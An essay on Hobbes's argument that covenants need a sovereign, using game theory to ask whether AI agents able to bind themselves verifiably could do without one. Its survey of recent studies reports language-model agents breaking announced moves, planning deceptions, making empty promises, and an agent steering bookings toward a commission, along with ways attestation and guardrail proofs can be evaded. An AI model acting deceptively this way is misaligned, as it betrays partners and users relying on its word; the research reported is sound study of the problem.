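# Hobbes on covenants without the sword, and machines that can verifiably bind themselves

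## Hobbes's argument and what a verifiable commitment is

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government live in a condition of war, which they can leave only by submitting to one supreme authority. He had lived through the political collapse that led to the English Civil War. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he came to believe that even the most oppressive government is a slight burden compared with the miseries of civil war, and that any government short of an absolute one tends to fall into such a war. He concluded that people should accept a sovereign, either a person or an assembly, with undivided and unlimited power, since a limit would start a new quarrel over who decides when the sovereign has crossed it.

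Part of Hobbes's argument is that people at war with one another could agree to stop but could not rely on the agreement, because nobody stands over them to enforce it. This is hard to dispute for human beings, since a person cannot give up his power to change his mind or let others inspect his will. AI agents, which are programs that plan and act through tools such as payment services or email, may be different, because code and hardware govern what they do and another party can in principle examine both. How much that would matter for Hobbes's conclusion depends on how much of his argument rests on the weakness of promises.

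### The argument of chapters 13 to 17

Hobbes calls life with no common power "the condition of mere nature", now usually called "the state of nature". His argument from there to the sovereign takes five chapters.

1. People are roughly equal in power. The weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger, so strength alone makes nobody safe. Equal ability gives rise to equal hope, and two people who want a thing they cannot both have become enemies.

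2. Everyone has a right to everything. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, Hobbes defines the right of nature as each man's liberty to preserve his own life by whatever means his own judgment recommends. Almost anything might turn out to be useful against an enemy, so the right has no boundary in practice, and Hobbes extends it even to other people's bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a state of perfectly private judgment: each party decides for itself what threatens it and what others owe it.

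3. Three things then cause quarrels. Competition makes people attack for gain. Diffidence, Hobbes's word for distrust, makes them attack for safety. Glory, the pleasure people take in their own power compared with that of others, makes them attack for reputation, and here a smile or a difference of opinion is provocation enough. Diffidence catches peaceable people as well. If nobody can tell who will attack, the most reasonable protection is what Hobbes calls anticipation, which means mastering as many others as possible before they grow dangerous. And because some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, those who would gladly stay within modest bounds cannot survive for long on defence alone.

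4. The result is war, though not constant fighting. Hobbes compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days and not a shower or two. War lasts for as long as people know that others are disposed to fight and have no assurance to the contrary. In the meantime there is no farming, building or trade worth the name, because nobody can count on keeping what he produces. There is also no injustice, because there is no law.

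5. Reason points to a way out. Each person should give up the right to all things, provided that others do the same, and keep only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. A mutual transfer of rights is a contract. Where one side delivers now and trusts the other to perform later, or where both are to perform later, Hobbes calls the agreement a covenant. A cash sale needs no trust and a loan does. A peace agreement is more like the loan, since what each side promises is to hold back tomorrow and the day after.

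6. Whoever performs first has nothing to rely on. In Hobbes's words, "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will performe after". Words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger unless people also fear some coercive power, and in the state of nature no such power exists: all are equal, and each judges for himself whether his fears are justified. The first performer therefore betrays himself to an enemy, against a right of self-defence that Hobbes thinks nobody can give away.

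7. A covenant that leaves both performances to the future is thus void in the state of nature upon any "reasonable suspition". Hobbes adds a restriction. The suspicion has to come from something new, such as a fresh sign that the other side is unwilling, because a fear that did not stop a man from promising cannot excuse him from performing. Nor does the rule release someone who has already had his benefit. A prisoner of war who has bought his life with the promise of a ransom owes the ransom, and in chapter 15, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, Hobbes defends keeping such promises against an imagined opponent, the Foole.

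8. Only a power that makes breach unprofitable can remove the suspicion. Chapter 15 asks for a power that compels everyone equally, by threat of "some punishment, greater than the benefit they expect" from breaking the covenant. Valid covenants begin when that power does.

9. No looser arrangement will serve. A small alliance fails because a slight addition to the other side is enough to tip the balance. A large multitude fails if its members follow their own judgments, since they disagree about how to use their strength and turn on one another once the common enemy has gone. A commander for one campaign fails when the campaign ends. What remains is for everyone to covenant with everyone else to give all their power and strength to one man or one assembly, submitting their wills to his will and "their judgements to his judgement".

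The best-known sentence in these chapters, that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", comes in chapter 17. In context, it concerns more than breach of contract. Hobbes means security against everyone, including people with whom one has never made an agreement. He has just observed that justice, modesty and mercy run against natural passions, which carry people towards partiality, pride and revenge. He then says that covenants without the sword have no strength to *secure* a man, and infers that where no power exists, or none great enough, everyone may lawfully rely on his own strength against all other men. His examples, neither of which involves a broken agreement, are families who lived by plunder and took honour from it, and kingdoms that expand "upon all pretenses of danger, and fear of invasion".

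In the chapter *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, Hobbes allows that if a great multitude could agree to observe justice without a common power to keep them in awe, then all mankind could, and there would be no need for government, "because there would be Peace without subjection". He means this as a reduction to absurdity, but it is also a fairly precise statement of what someone who hopes to do without a sovereign has to show. Later in the chapter he asks why bees and ants can live together with no ruler, and gives six differences between them and human beings. For instance, people compete for honour, many think themselves wiser than those who govern, and some can make good look like evil by skilful speech. Only the last difference concerns covenants. Human agreement, unlike that of the insects, is artificial rather than natural, so it needs something else to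 sustain it.

### The first performer's problem in numbers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, concisely describes the first performer's position. Suppose two parties have made a covenant and each can perform or withhold. The first number in each cell is the first party's payoff, and the second is the other party's.

| | Second party performs | Second party withholds |
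|---|---|---|
| **First party performs** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First party withholds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A party gains one point by withholding, whatever the other side does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other performs, and 1 instead of 0 if the other withholds. Both therefore withhold and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had performed.

The parties to Hobbes's covenant also act in sequence. Once the first has performed, the second gets 2 for keeping its word and 3 for taking the benefit without performing, so it breaks its word. The first party can work this out beforehand, so it expects 0 if it performs and 1 if it doesn't, and it never performs. Neither party needs a bad character for this to happen, as long as each knows the payoffs and expects the other to act on them.

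A sovereign changes these payoffs by imposing a penalty *f* for withholding. Exploiting a partner then yields 3 − *f*, which is less than the 2 for performing if *f* is greater than 1. This matches chapter 15's requirement that the punishment exceed the gain from the breach, which here is 1. If the sovereign catches only a fraction *q* of offenders, *qf* has to exceed 1, so a ruler who catches half of them needs a penalty above 2. Once the parties know the penalty is in place, the first performer's fear is, as Hobbes says, no longer reasonable.

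Another way to change the game, which requires no punishment, is to remove the option worth 3. If the second party cannot keep the benefit without performing in turn, the first party compares 2 with 1 and performs.

The table has limits as a reading of Hobbes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the prisoner's dilemma as one of several explanations of conflict that scholars have found in his text and still debate. Others are that people are too short-sighted to follow their long-term interest, or that the passions of a few, or of everyone to some degree, overrule calmer judgment. The dilemma fits the passage on the first performer well but the rest of the argument less well, because the payoffs leave out pride and the two parties never disagree about what counts as performing.

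### What a verifiable commitment is

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that the bonds by which men oblige themselves have their strength "not from their own Nature" but from fear of what follows if they break them, for "nothing is more easily broken then a mans word". A verifiable commitment would be the kind of bond he rules out, one that holds by its own nature. It restricts an agent's own future action and has three parts.

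The agent cannot undo the commitment. If the second party can restore its old options when the time comes, it can still take the payoff of 3, and the first party has gained nothing. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the standard example from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve.

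Others can check a verifiable commitment before they act. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel has to do it where the other driver can see. If nobody else can see a restriction, the party who performs first remains as suspicious as before, even if the restriction is real. The check has to establish what the restriction forbids and that it applies to the agent in question rather than to a well-behaved copy.

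The agent can make its commitment conditional. If both parties in the table must choose at the same moment and one binds itself to perform unconditionally, the other gets 3 by withholding and 2 by performing, so it withholds and the committed party gets 0. If the first party instead commits to perform only if the other is verifiably committed too, the other gets 2 by making the same commitment and 1 by not making it. Hobbes's rule of peace has this form, since it requires a man to be willing to lay down his right to all things "when others are so too". People in his state of nature lack a way to find out whether others are willing.

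Researchers have proposed four main forms:

- With readable code, each agent is a program that the other can inspect before acting, and game theorists call a stable pair of such programs a program equilibrium.
- With attested hardware, a processor runs the agent's code in a sealed region and signs a statement that identifies the code.
- With escrow, a third party or a piece of software holds the money or goods and releases them when the agreed condition comes true.
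- With delegation to a mediator, both agents hand the decision, or the power to carry it out, to a third party that acts for them on terms settled in advance.

These overlap in practice. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also discusses assurance contracts, which are conditional commitments among many parties. Each pledge takes effect only if enough other people pledge, as on the fundraising site Kickstarter.

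### What AI agents can do at present

AI agents often depart from what they have announced when nothing enforces it, as Hobbes would have expected. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six well-known games in which every player announces a move and then chooses one privately. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios on average. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had chosen to make, and stronger models have since replaced those nine. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, used repeated games and recorded each model's private plan before its announcement. Where deception was most common, over 90% of the deviations were already in the plan. But the same model could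 be perfectly honest in one game and almost never honest in another, and some models took announcements as binding while others did not. A partner therefore cannot learn much from a model's record in a different setting.

Hobbes held that a promise to do something known to be impossible is not a covenant. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots make such promises, such as saying "I will remind you tomorrow" when they will not run again until the user writes. Given no tools and no description of their situation, four small open models failed in this or a closely related way in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for a frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol did better mostly by declining or asking questions. Even when it had a suitable tool, it sometimes made a promise without making the tool call needed to keep it.

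Agents do better when something outside them carries out the agreement. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, built a board game that comes close to Hobbes's first-performer problem. Two players cross coloured squares, each holding chips for only some of the colours, and each can promise to supply chips for the other's later moves. When the promises were not binding, six models broke them 32% of the time on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small model Qwen-3-30B. When the players could instead negotiate a contract that software executed automatically, their joint score rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. The trial was small, with mostly one run per board, and each model played a copy of itself. The players wrote their own terms, but the experimenters built the enforcement into the game, which moved the chips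 and gave a score of zero to any player who could not hand over what the contract required.

For an agent to bind itself with no such referee, others need to be able to see what it is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) achieved a limited version of this in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They ran a working agent inside a sealed region of an Amazon cloud server, so that any user could verify that a particular published safety filter had handled a reply. This slowed the agent by about 34%, and the check caught every simulated attempt at tampering. But the proof covers only the filter. The agent stays secret, the filter makes mistakes, and a dishonest developer can look for outputs that get past it. More generally, *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that attestation establishes which code is running, not whether the code is benign. An owner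 who keeps the code private can show that something ran correctly without showing what it will do. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which an auditor reads the code and ties the findings to its digital fingerprint, which the hardware can then confirm.

Publishing a language model's code would not be enough to verify its commitments. Leskelä expects that advanced systems built by present methods may be about as opaque to one another as human brains are, so even a full copy would not tell a partner what the system will do. One response is to have the model write a short program that plays in its place. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tried this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* and saw both cooperative and deceptive programs emerge. Verification also has physical weaknesses. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that an owner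 may change code after the inspection, and that attackers have extracted secrets from sealed hardware by measuring, for example, the timing of its memory.

The most complete design so far, described in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), checks an agent's actions without inspecting the agent itself. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock and must submit a mathematical proof that each action it requests keeps the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the action runs only if the proof is valid. In the paper's example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that caps the trip's cost at 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the passport go only to the consulate. The agency's agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays it a commission, but the hotel has no qualifying rating, so no valid proof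 exists and the booking is blocked. The Airlock also holds a 300-euro fee and releases it once the agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place, without further approval from the family. The guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world. Where a term needs judgment, such as how good a hotel is, they appoint an expert procedure at the start and accept its verdict as the truth. The construction covers only one agent under one contract.

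Most of these devices have two practical limits. Chan and colleagues observe that automatic contracts work only where a reliable digital source reports the relevant facts, and such sources seldom exist for facts like the condition of a building. They also note that if a commitment consists of changes to the agent itself, its user can switch the agent off. Such a commitment fails the first part of the definition, because the user can undo it even if the agent can't. By late 2026 agents could bind particular actions, such as a payment or the release of a document, inside a system set up for the purpose, but none of these systems could bind an agent's conduct as a whole.

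Suppose that the engineering succeeds anyway, and that agents can bind themselves as fully as the definition requires. Which steps of Hobbes's argument would then fail? The obvious candidate is the passage on the first performer, because it is directly about the weakness of words. But equality, diffidence, glory and private judgment all enter the argument before anyone has promised anything, and the sovereign of chapter 17 receives people's judgments as well as their strength.

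## The case that the sovereign exists to make promises binding

On the simplest reading of *Leviathan*, the first performer's problem is the whole case for a sovereign. People would live in peace if they could rely on one another's promises. They can't, so they set up a power that punishes anyone who breaks one. It follows that agents able to bind themselves don't need such a power. Michael Munger of Duke University, writing for Econlib, draws much the same conclusion about human beings. He agrees with Hobbes that people are worse off when they can't make credible commitments, but he thinks Hobbes was wrong that only a sovereign could make commitments credible. Munger's substitutes include smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out, and blockchains, which are records that many computers share.

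### What Hobbes's text supports

The best evidence for this view is in chapter 15, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, where Hobbes defines injustice as the breaking of a covenant. Covenants are void in the state of nature because whoever performs first fears that the other party will not, so nothing can be unjust "till the cause of such feare be taken away". He introduces the coercive power only after this. Read in that order, his argument requires that the fear be removed, and coercive power is the only means he knows of. An agent that has visibly lost the ability to cheat removes the fear more thoroughly than a judge could, since a judge punishes breaches but cannot prevent them all.

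In the same passage, Hobbes also gives the power the task of securing the property that people acquire by contract. He says that where everyone has a right to everything, nobody has anything of his own. Agents could partly establish property by committing not to take what others hold, but this would protect the holder only against agents that had made the commitment.

The other main piece of evidence is Hobbes's remark that people would have "Peace without subjection" if they all agreed to observe "Justice, and other Lawes of Nature" without being forced to. He thought the supposition absurd, but self-binding agents seem to make it true. Justice is the keeping of covenants, so agents that cannot break their covenants observe it automatically. The other laws of nature include gratitude for gifts, pardon for offenders who repent and give security for the future, a ban on showing hatred or contempt,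 and a rule against reserving any right that one would refuse to others. These are not covenants, but most of them prescribe conduct, so agents could write them into covenants and bind themselves to those. The rule about reserved rights already resembles a conditional commitment.

Hobbes imagines a multitude that actually consents to observe the laws, whereas verifiable commitment only gives agents the ability to do so. An agent that can commit but declines to remains in a state of war with the rest.

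Hobbes's earlier theory of promising suits machines rather well. According to Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, Hobbes thought in *The Elements of Law* and *De Cive*, which preceded *Leviathan*, that a person who truly wills a contract makes it physically necessary that he carry it out. In this theory, the will is the outcome of a mechanical weighing of advantages, and once it is fixed the action follows. Sincere promises are therefore never too weak to bind, but some people only pretend to will what they promise. Kiesselbach reads these books as giving the sovereign the job of making sure that vows express real wills. Someone who could inspect the mechanism that produces the will could do that job without a sword.

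By 1651 Hobbes had dropped the theory. Kiesselbach suggests reasons including that it could not explain why people already bound by a social contract might still rebel, and that it left no room for void contracts. A machine that really cannot go back on its word avoids the first problem but makes the second worse, because it cannot undo a bad commitment.

### Gauthier, Kavka and Hampton

In the twentieth century, David Gauthier, Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton used game theory to reconstruct Hobbes's argument. All three gave a central role to distrust among people who reason about their own interests, but they disagreed about why such people fail to cooperate.

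Gauthier's *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) treats the state of nature as a single prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is always the better move. Schaefer and Sohn (2021) note in *Unravelling into war* that he compared it with international disarmament. Mintoff, in *Gauthier on Rational Cooperation*, applies the same structure to the right to all things, where I do better by keeping my right to use force whether or not my neighbour gives up his, so we end up with a balance of terror instead of a calmer peace. If this is the right game, a conditional commitment solves it completely, because neither side can then keep its weapons while the other disarms.

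Schaefer and Sohn doubt that the prisoner's dilemma fits Hobbes. It gives everyone the same preferences, while Hobbes says that some people would be content to live within modest bounds. It also leaves no role for fear, because attacking is the better choice whatever the other person does. These are good objections to Gauthier's interpretation of Hobbes. They do less to weaken the view that the sovereign exists to make promises binding, because a sovereign should have an easier task with people who want peace and lack only assurance than with people who prefer to cheat. Michael Moehler's assurance-game model describes people of the first kind.

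In Kavka's state of nature, people meet repeatedly and so benefit from a good reputation, but he still concluded that the condition has a "multiparty prisoner's dilemma structure and hence must be abandoned" (quoted in Haji 1989, *The "inescapable" prisoner's dilemma*). How much repetition helps depends on whether the players know when it will stop. If everyone knows which meeting is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in the meeting before it then can't secure any later cooperation, so nobody has a reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. If there is no known end and people care enough about later rounds, they may cooperate without a sovereign, but they may also fight. Schaefer and Sohn point out that the endless game has a great many stable outcomes, so it cannot establish Hobbes's claim that war is inevitable.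 A verifiable commitment avoids the problem of a known end because it still binds the players in the last round.

Hampton (1986), in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition*, compared explanations of the conflict based on rational calculation with those based on passion, and defended a third based on shortsightedness. According to *Critical Notice*, Zenzinger's review of the book, some people are too dull to see that the game repeats, while others see this but care too little about the future for it to affect what they do. Prudent people would gladly cooperate with one another, but they also hold back because they cannot tell whom they are dealing with and could lose everything if exploited. Schaefer and Sohn object that violence would then break out only where some people are foolish, which Hobbes never says.

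If Hampton is right, commitment would still help shortsighted people, because it makes cooperation worthwhile within a single encounter. A borrower who thinks only of today will bind himself to repay if that is how he gets the money today. Keeping a good reputation would require him to give up something now for the sake of later dealings, which he cannot do.

Zenzinger's arithmetic shows how much a prudent person's decision to cooperate should depend on recognition. He supposes that mutual cooperation is worth 3 to her and mutual non-cooperation 1. The stranger she meets will cooperate only if he is prudent himself and recognises that she is. If prudent people recognise one another half the time, she should cooperate only where more than 60% of the population is prudent. If they recognise one another 60% of the time, the threshold is 50%. (His sum double-counts strangers who are both shortsighted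 and unable to recognise her. Corrected for this, the thresholds are 50% and about 42%.) With perfect recognition, the threshold drops to 25% on either way of counting. Verifiable commitments would do better still, because she could check whether the particular stranger was bound and cooperate only if he was.

### The Foole

Hobbes himself raises an objection to the hope that people will keep covenants out of self-interest. His Foole says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole admits that people make covenants and that the world calls it unjust to break them, but he asks whether breaking one may sometimes be reasonable, particularly when the prize is large enough to put a man beyond everyone else's power. His example is an heir who kills his father for the crown.

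Hobbes considers only cases where the other party has already performed or some power will compel him to. He excludes promises with no security on either side because he says they are not covenants. In the usual case, then, the Foole is the second party in the first performer's problem, choosing between a payoff of 2 for keeping his word and 3 for breaking it.

Hobbes first replies that if an action could be expected to destroy a man, an accident that saves him does not make it wise. He then argues that in a state of war nobody can survive by his own strength, so everyone needs confederates. A man who breaks his covenant, "and consequently declareth that he thinks he may with reason do so", can enter or remain in an alliance only through its members' error, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on that error. It is therefore unwise to break a covenant for the extra point, because doing so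 risks the loss of all future protection.

Most readers have noticed that this argument works only against a covenant-breaker whom others can identify. Kiesselbach points out that Hobbes never asks what happens if the breaker is safe, and that the Latin *Leviathan* of 1668 drops the words about declaring. He takes the cut as a sign that Hobbes saw the gap and had no answer to it. Kinch Hoekstra more charitably argues that Hobbes meant to refute only people who announce their contempt for justice, in words or by flagrant conduct. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, rejects this reading because the fool in the psalm Hobbes is adapting speaks first in his heart, and because the Latin text calls him *insipiens*, which she takes to mean a madman rather than Hoekstra's windbag. She may well be right about the word, but that does not help Hobbes's argument,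 since a silent cheat whom nobody catches still keeps what he took.

*Covenants and reputations* (Vanderschraaf, 2007) uses a model to work out how often a community must catch its cheats for Hobbes's reply to succeed. People meet in pairs, and each may perform, double-cross or refuse to deal. If both perform, each gets 1. A refusal yields nothing, and double-crossing a partner who performs yields 1 + *g*. Honest members perform with anyone in good standing and boycott everyone else. A breach becomes public with probability *q*.

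If *g* is 1 and everyone finds a partner in every round, cheating adds 1 to the cheater's payoff now and, with probability *q*, subtracts 1 in every later round. Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth *d* times as much as the same payoff now, where *d* is less than 1. Losing 1 in every later round is then equivalent to losing *d*/(1 − *d*) now. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when *q* times that amount is at least 1, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

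| Chance that a breach becomes public | Smallest *d* at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 0% | none |

Vanderschraaf also simulated communities whose members learn about cheats only through gossip. Players moved around a grid of 2,500 cells, 70% of them occupied, and exchanged lists of known cheats when they met. Half were honest and half were Fooles. Fooles who cheated every time and told the truth about it did badly. When he let them cheat one time in three and list their victims as cheats, they did better than the honest players throughout the 500 rounds. In longer runs with these Fooles, the honest players eventually came out ahead when Fooles were a quarter of the population, but steadily lost when Fooles were three quarters. Vanderschraaf concludes that Hobbes's reply needs some institution that makes breaches common knowledge, and that a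 society with such an institution might not need a government to punish breaches.

With a verifiable commitment, *q* no longer matters. The first performer checks beforehand what the other party is able to do, so there is no breach to discover afterwards. The result also doesn't depend on how much anyone cares about the future. In Gauthier's later theory of recognisable dispositions, too, others judge a person by what they can see in him beforehand rather than by his record.

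Verification also works in the harder case described in *The Invisible Foole* (Vanderschraaf, 2009). In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible. Vanderschraaf gives the Foole this ring and the power to look like someone else, so he can enter a covenant in disguise and vanish when his turn comes to perform. Vanderschraaf replies on Hobbes's behalf that the ring may stop working one day, or that the Foole may cheat so often that people stop dealing with anyone, including him. Neither reply does much for the people he cheats. AI agents are closer to having these powers than people are, because an operator can start a new copy under a new name. But a partner that can verify the restriction on the particular agent it is dealing with doesn't need to know the agent's name or history.

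A commitment protects only against the breaches it covers. An agent that has bound only its payments can still behave like the Foole in everything else. The Foole's main example is seizing a crown, which people writing a contract about payments would not think to include.

### Can people who cannot bind themselves create a sovereign?

The Foole's argument threatens the sovereign as well as ordinary contracts, because a commonwealth by agreement starts with a covenant. Zenzinger observes in *The Resurgence of the Foole* that if Hobbes cannot answer the Foole, people will not keep contracts and so will not make them, including the contract that founds society. Vanderschraaf, following Hampton and Kavka, adds the opposite worry that if Hobbes's answer succeeds completely, people will keep their covenants without a government.

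In Hobbes's founding covenant in chapter 17, every man tells every other that he gives up his right of governing himself to this man or assembly, "on this condition, that thou give up thy Right to him". Each person promises future obedience in return for everyone else's, but no power yet exists to enforce these promises, so by the rule of chapter 15 the covenant ought to be void. *Political Philosophy Fall 2022* (2022), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, makes the same point about a non-aggression pact. The notes rank the outcomes of breaking or keeping the pact exactly as they rank those of attacking or waiting without one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau all supposed that individuals could bind themselves before they entered the social contract, as David Hume emphasised in the eighteenth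 century.

Zenzinger's review of Hampton uses the name "Hobbes's dilemma" for the problem that people who need a sovereign cannot institute one, while people who could institute one would not need it.

Hampton, who pressed the problem, also offered a reply. She argued that people can be stuck in prisoner's dilemmas with one another without being in one when they choose a ruler. Once a candidate has a following, anyone who holds out faces the combined strength of the ruler and his supporters, so even a shortsighted person can see that submitting is the better choice whatever the neighbours do. People must still decide who will rule. Everyone would like the post but prefers any single ruler to several, much as a couple with different tastes would still rather spend the evening together. People could settle this by offering favours to those who give way, by bargaining, or by voting in rounds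 and dropping the candidates who cannot win.

The ruler then needs police, and each subject would rather somebody else took the risk of serving. Hampton answers with a version of Hume's example of neighbours who want to drain a meadow. If there are three neighbours and the work takes two, a neighbour whose help would make the difference does better to help than to stay at home.

Zenzinger thinks that Hampton's own explanation of the war defeats these solutions. Favours, bargaining and repeated ballots all require foresight, and she explains the war by supposing that many people in the state of nature lack it. The prudent could found the commonwealth by themselves and force the rest to join, but only if there were enough of them to control the rest, and with that many prudent people there would be less conflict to escape. Haji goes further and argues, against Hampton, that choosing a sovereign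 does involve problems like the prisoner's dilemma.

Another reply appeals to conquest. Hobbes allows that a sovereign can arise by acquisition, when a victor spares his enemies' lives on condition that they obey. The losers benefit at once, like the prisoner who owes a ransom, so nobody has to trust a promise from someone who has not yet received anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes regards this route as just as legitimate as agreement, since both rest on fear. Zenzinger objects that a conqueror needs armed followers who will risk their lives for him, and that the threat that keeps them obedient must itself come from armed followers. This objection is less persuasive than the rest of his case, because Hobbes's other example of acquisition is a father who rules his children, and a power that starts in one household could recruit as it grows. Conquest may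 therefore get human beings out of the dilemma, but accepting this reply means giving up the idea that free people create their ruler by mutual promise.

Agents with verifiable commitments could make the founding covenant just as Hobbes wrote it. Each would bind itself to obey on condition that the others were bound too, and some could bind themselves to serve as the police. On Zenzinger's argument, they would have no reason to make this covenant, since they could keep their contracts anyway. But this half of the dilemma assumes that a sovereign only enforces contracts, which is the point in dispute. If he also has to judge quarrels that no contract provided for, or restrain those who never agreed to anything, these agents might have good reason to found a commonwealth. The dilemma is a serious problem for Hobbes's account of how human beings leave the state of nature, but it is not separate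 evidence that self-binding agents could do without a ruler.

### The bees and the ants

Hobbes's comparison of humans with bees and ants is a way to test this position. If the sovereign exists only to make promises binding, most of the six differences he finds between them should concern promises.

1. *Honour.* Competition for honour leads people to envy, hatred and finally war. The cause here is glory, and it operates whether or not anyone has promised anything.

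2. *Private and common good.* An insect that pursues its own good procures the common good as well. This sounds like the prisoner's dilemma, in which private and common good come apart, and someone who thinks promises are the whole problem could fairly claim half of it. But the reason Hobbes gives is that a man's joy consists in comparing himself with others, so that he "can relish nothing but what is eminent". That is glory again, and a covenant that leaves both sides equally better off does not satisfy it.

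3. *Criticism of government.* People who think themselves wiser than those in charge pull the public in different directions until there is civil war. This is private judgment, with some pride mixed in.

4. *Speech.* Skilful speakers stir up discontent. The cause is again private judgment, here misled by someone else's words. Arash Abizadeh gives disagreement of this general kind the leading place in Hobbes's theory of war.

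5. *Injury and damage.* Insects cannot tell a wrong from a mere harm, so they take no offence while they are comfortable. Man is most troublesome when he is most at ease, because that is when he loves to display his wisdom and control those who govern. Hobbes's distinction does involve covenants. In chapter 15 he says that only the person to whom a covenant was made can suffer an injury, while others may suffer damage from the same act. If a servant fails to give a stranger the money his master told him to give, the stranger is out of pocket but the master is the one wronged. Covenants therefore create a new way to feel wronged, and making them stronger would not remove it. The difference belongs under private judgment and pride.

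6. *Natural and artificial agreement.* Human agreement rests on covenant only, and needs something else to make it last. This is the weakness of promises.

Hobbes doesn't rank the six reasons, so the fact that only one concerns covenants doesn't prove that the other five matter more. But his direct explanation of why human beings need coercion and other social creatures don't includes several causes that operate even when everyone keeps his word.

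Someone who still thinks promises are the main issue might answer that the list describes human nature, and that AI agents could be more like bees. Perhaps they could in part, since the first two differences would not apply to an agent that cared nothing for its standing. But the third and fourth depend on reason and speech, which Hobbes says the insects lack and which AI agents have. Two agents with no vanity may still disagree about how to run their common business, and either may be good at making its own plan look better than it is.

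A better answer takes the six as steps in one argument. On this reading, the first five, which include pride and disagreement, explain why people do not agree by nature and so have to rely on covenants. The last explains why those covenants need a sovereign to support them. Hobbes's description of life under the sovereign supports this reading, because nobody is cured of envy. Subjects go on thinking themselves wiser than the government and keep the peace because they are afraid to break it. If it is enough to bind people through fear, it should also be enough to bind them through code.

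This is a good reply for agents that have bound themselves, on the matters their commitments cover, but it leaves out part of what Hobbes says under his sixth heading. The common power exists to keep people in awe and also "to direct their actions to the Common Benefit", and the second task is not enforcement. Agents that could not break a covenant would still have to decide which covenants to make and what to do where they had made none, and Hobbes expected people who follow their own judgments to disagree about both.

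## How agents that can inspect each other bind themselves

An agent that can make a binding promise still needs a reason to make one. In the first performer's game, each party gets 2 if both perform and 1 if both withhold, while a party that cheats gets 3 and its victim gets 0. An agent that binds itself to perform gives up the chance of 3, and gains only if other agents can see the commitment and respond to it. Philosophers and game theorists have worked out how much others need to see, first for people whose characters are partly visible and later for computer programs that can read one another's code.

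### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends morality as a rational limit on the pursuit of self-interest. Economists usually equate rationality with that pursuit, so any limit on it looks irrational. Gauthier starts from cases like the first performer's, where everyone ends up worse off if each person directly pursues his own interest, and asks what kind of person would do better.

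He compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action that benefits him most at the time, so he cheats anyone who performs first. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people she expects to keep them, even when cheating would benefit her more, and refuses to cooperate with everyone else. She still cares about her own interests, and her advantage is that other constrained maximisers will deal with her.

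The size of this advantage depends on how well people can read one another. If characters were fully visible, two constrained maximisers would always get 2 each, and a straightforward maximiser would never get more than 1. If characters were invisible, a straightforward maximiser could pass for a constrained one and get 3. Gauthier supposes that real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their characters better than by guessing, but not perfectly.

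Suppose constrained maximisers make up a share *r* of the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability *p* and both perform. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for a constrained one with probability *q*, and he cheats her. In all other cases, both sides withhold and each get 1.

A constrained maximiser therefore gains 1 over that baseline when she finds a partner and loses 1 when someone cheats her. Her average payoff is 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximiser gains 2 whenever he fools a constrained one, so his average payoff is 1 + 2*rq*. Hers is higher when *rp* is greater than *q*(1 + *r*), or in other words when

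*p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

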